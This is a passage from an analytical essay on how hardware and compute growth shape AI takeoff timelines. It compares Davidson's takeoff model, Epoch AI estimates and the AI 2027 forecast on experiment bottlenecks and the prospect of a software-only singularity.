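The second column of the table below applies this to a hundredfold increase in hardware. The other two columns cover Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute, for a developer whose share of the stock grows 1.5x a year. Software initially improves 3.5x a year, the estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In the third column, it keeps improving at that rate regardless of hardware growth. In the last, its growth rate rises in proportion to that of the developer's compute.

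| Growth of the stock | 100x hardware | 10,000x effective compute, software independent | 10,000x effective compute, software tied to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25x a year | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 2.5x a year | 5.0 years | 3.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 3x a year | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |

Raising growth from 2.25x to 3x brings forward a threshold set by hardware alone by 18 months. It brings forward a threshold set by effective compute by only about five months if software progress is independent of hardware, and by about nine if software progress depends on hardware. The calculation leaves out automation, which would shorten all of these times.

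Errors in the starting stock matter even less. The stock at the end of 2025 was 14% larger than Dean forecast, which is two months of growth at 2.25x a year. Uncertainty about how much compute full automation needs is far larger. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the first entry in the third column rises by 11 months.

### Faster growth now, less room later

Hardware growth before takeoff can also make takeoff slower. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* describes how a developer could cause a very fast takeoff by buying most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year and training a model 100 times larger than any before it. That jump is possible only if earlier training runs used a small share of the world's chips, so it can't happen if developers have already scaled up.

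At Davidson's growth rates without automation, the time needed to cross a hundredfold gap depends on how much the largest training run's share can still grow. If the share starts to grow only when AI can do 20% of tasks, and can still rise tenfold, crossing the gap takes about three years. If the share has already reached its limit, only more chips, faster chips and better software can help, and crossing takes almost six years. But in the second case AI reaches the 20% milestone three years earlier because the training runs are larger, so both cases finish at about the same time.

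Full automation comes sooner in the second world than in the first, even though takeoff lasts longer, because the second world has useful AI for three more years and that AI speeds up research. Davidson notes the same trade-off for any fixed training requirement. He also mentions that early scaling could bring the wake-up forward and leave less time for safety work.

Training runs still have some room for a surge in size. If the largest runs of 2026 used 10²⁷ operations, they used about 0.1% of the operations that all the chips delivered by mid-2026 could perform in a year. Davidson's 10% limit would allow runs 100 times larger, down from a factor of 1,000 in 2022.

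Developers are increasing training compute partly by running training for longer and by moving chips to training from other work, but both methods have limits. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4x longer each year since 2020, which accounts for around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms, and runs could reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that labs could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for one or two more years by moving chips from other work.

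### Does hardware matter once AI does the research?

These calculations could matter much less if AI can improve itself on the chips it already has. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, a number usually called r. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, but if r is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows.

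Davidson sets r at 1.25, with a range of 0.8 to 5. Progress in image recognition suggested 2.5, but he halved it because researchers get quicker feedback there than they would on general AI. He also expects the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less. If it takes one month, and AI researchers need only chips to run on, a thousandfold improvement in efficiency would take about six months at r = 1.25 and about two years at r = 0.8. Davidson thinks self-accelerating software progress, known as a software-only singularity, is more likely than not.

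The usual objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments. A lab that gained a million AI researchers but no chips could run no more experiments than before, so most of the new researchers would have little to do. Davidson's model includes this limit, and he concedes that expensive experiments or training runs lasting months could slow progress.

Dean expects the limit to matter a great deal. In the AI 2027 forecast, the leading company uses only 6% of its computing to run AI researchers in late 2027, because more would be wasted without more experiments. Experiments get 35%, up from 4% in 2024, an increase from 10,000 H100e to about 5 million. The forecast's software explosion takes place with 500 times as much hardware for experiments as in 2024. Within 2027, however, experimental computing grows only about fivefold, while the forecast speedup of AI research grows from 4x to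 2,000x, so nearly all of that acceleration has to come from the AIs themselves.

Actual spending also suggests that experiments are already costly. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Dean's figure of 4% for experiments in 2024 therefore looks low, although Dean counts the generation of training data separately.

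*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes the strongest claim about hardware. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. As a test, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute in the same way in both families, despite their different algorithms. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the disputed claim that finding better algorithms takes more compute.

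Supporters of the software-only view can answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. In the fastest simulations from its model, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last, while extra coding ability adds less and less because experiments are the bottleneck. In other simulations, the acceleration fades and reaching superintelligence requires more chips. The model leaves out the possibility that AI labs could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

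Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, adjusts its results by hand to account for what it omits. He raises the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The three-year adjustment mostly accounts for AI speeding up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Chips take months to make and factories take years to build, so AI could do little to increase the supply of chips during a six-month software explosion. If the explosion took two years, the stock would grow about fivefold at 2.25x a year even if AI did nothing to speed up production.
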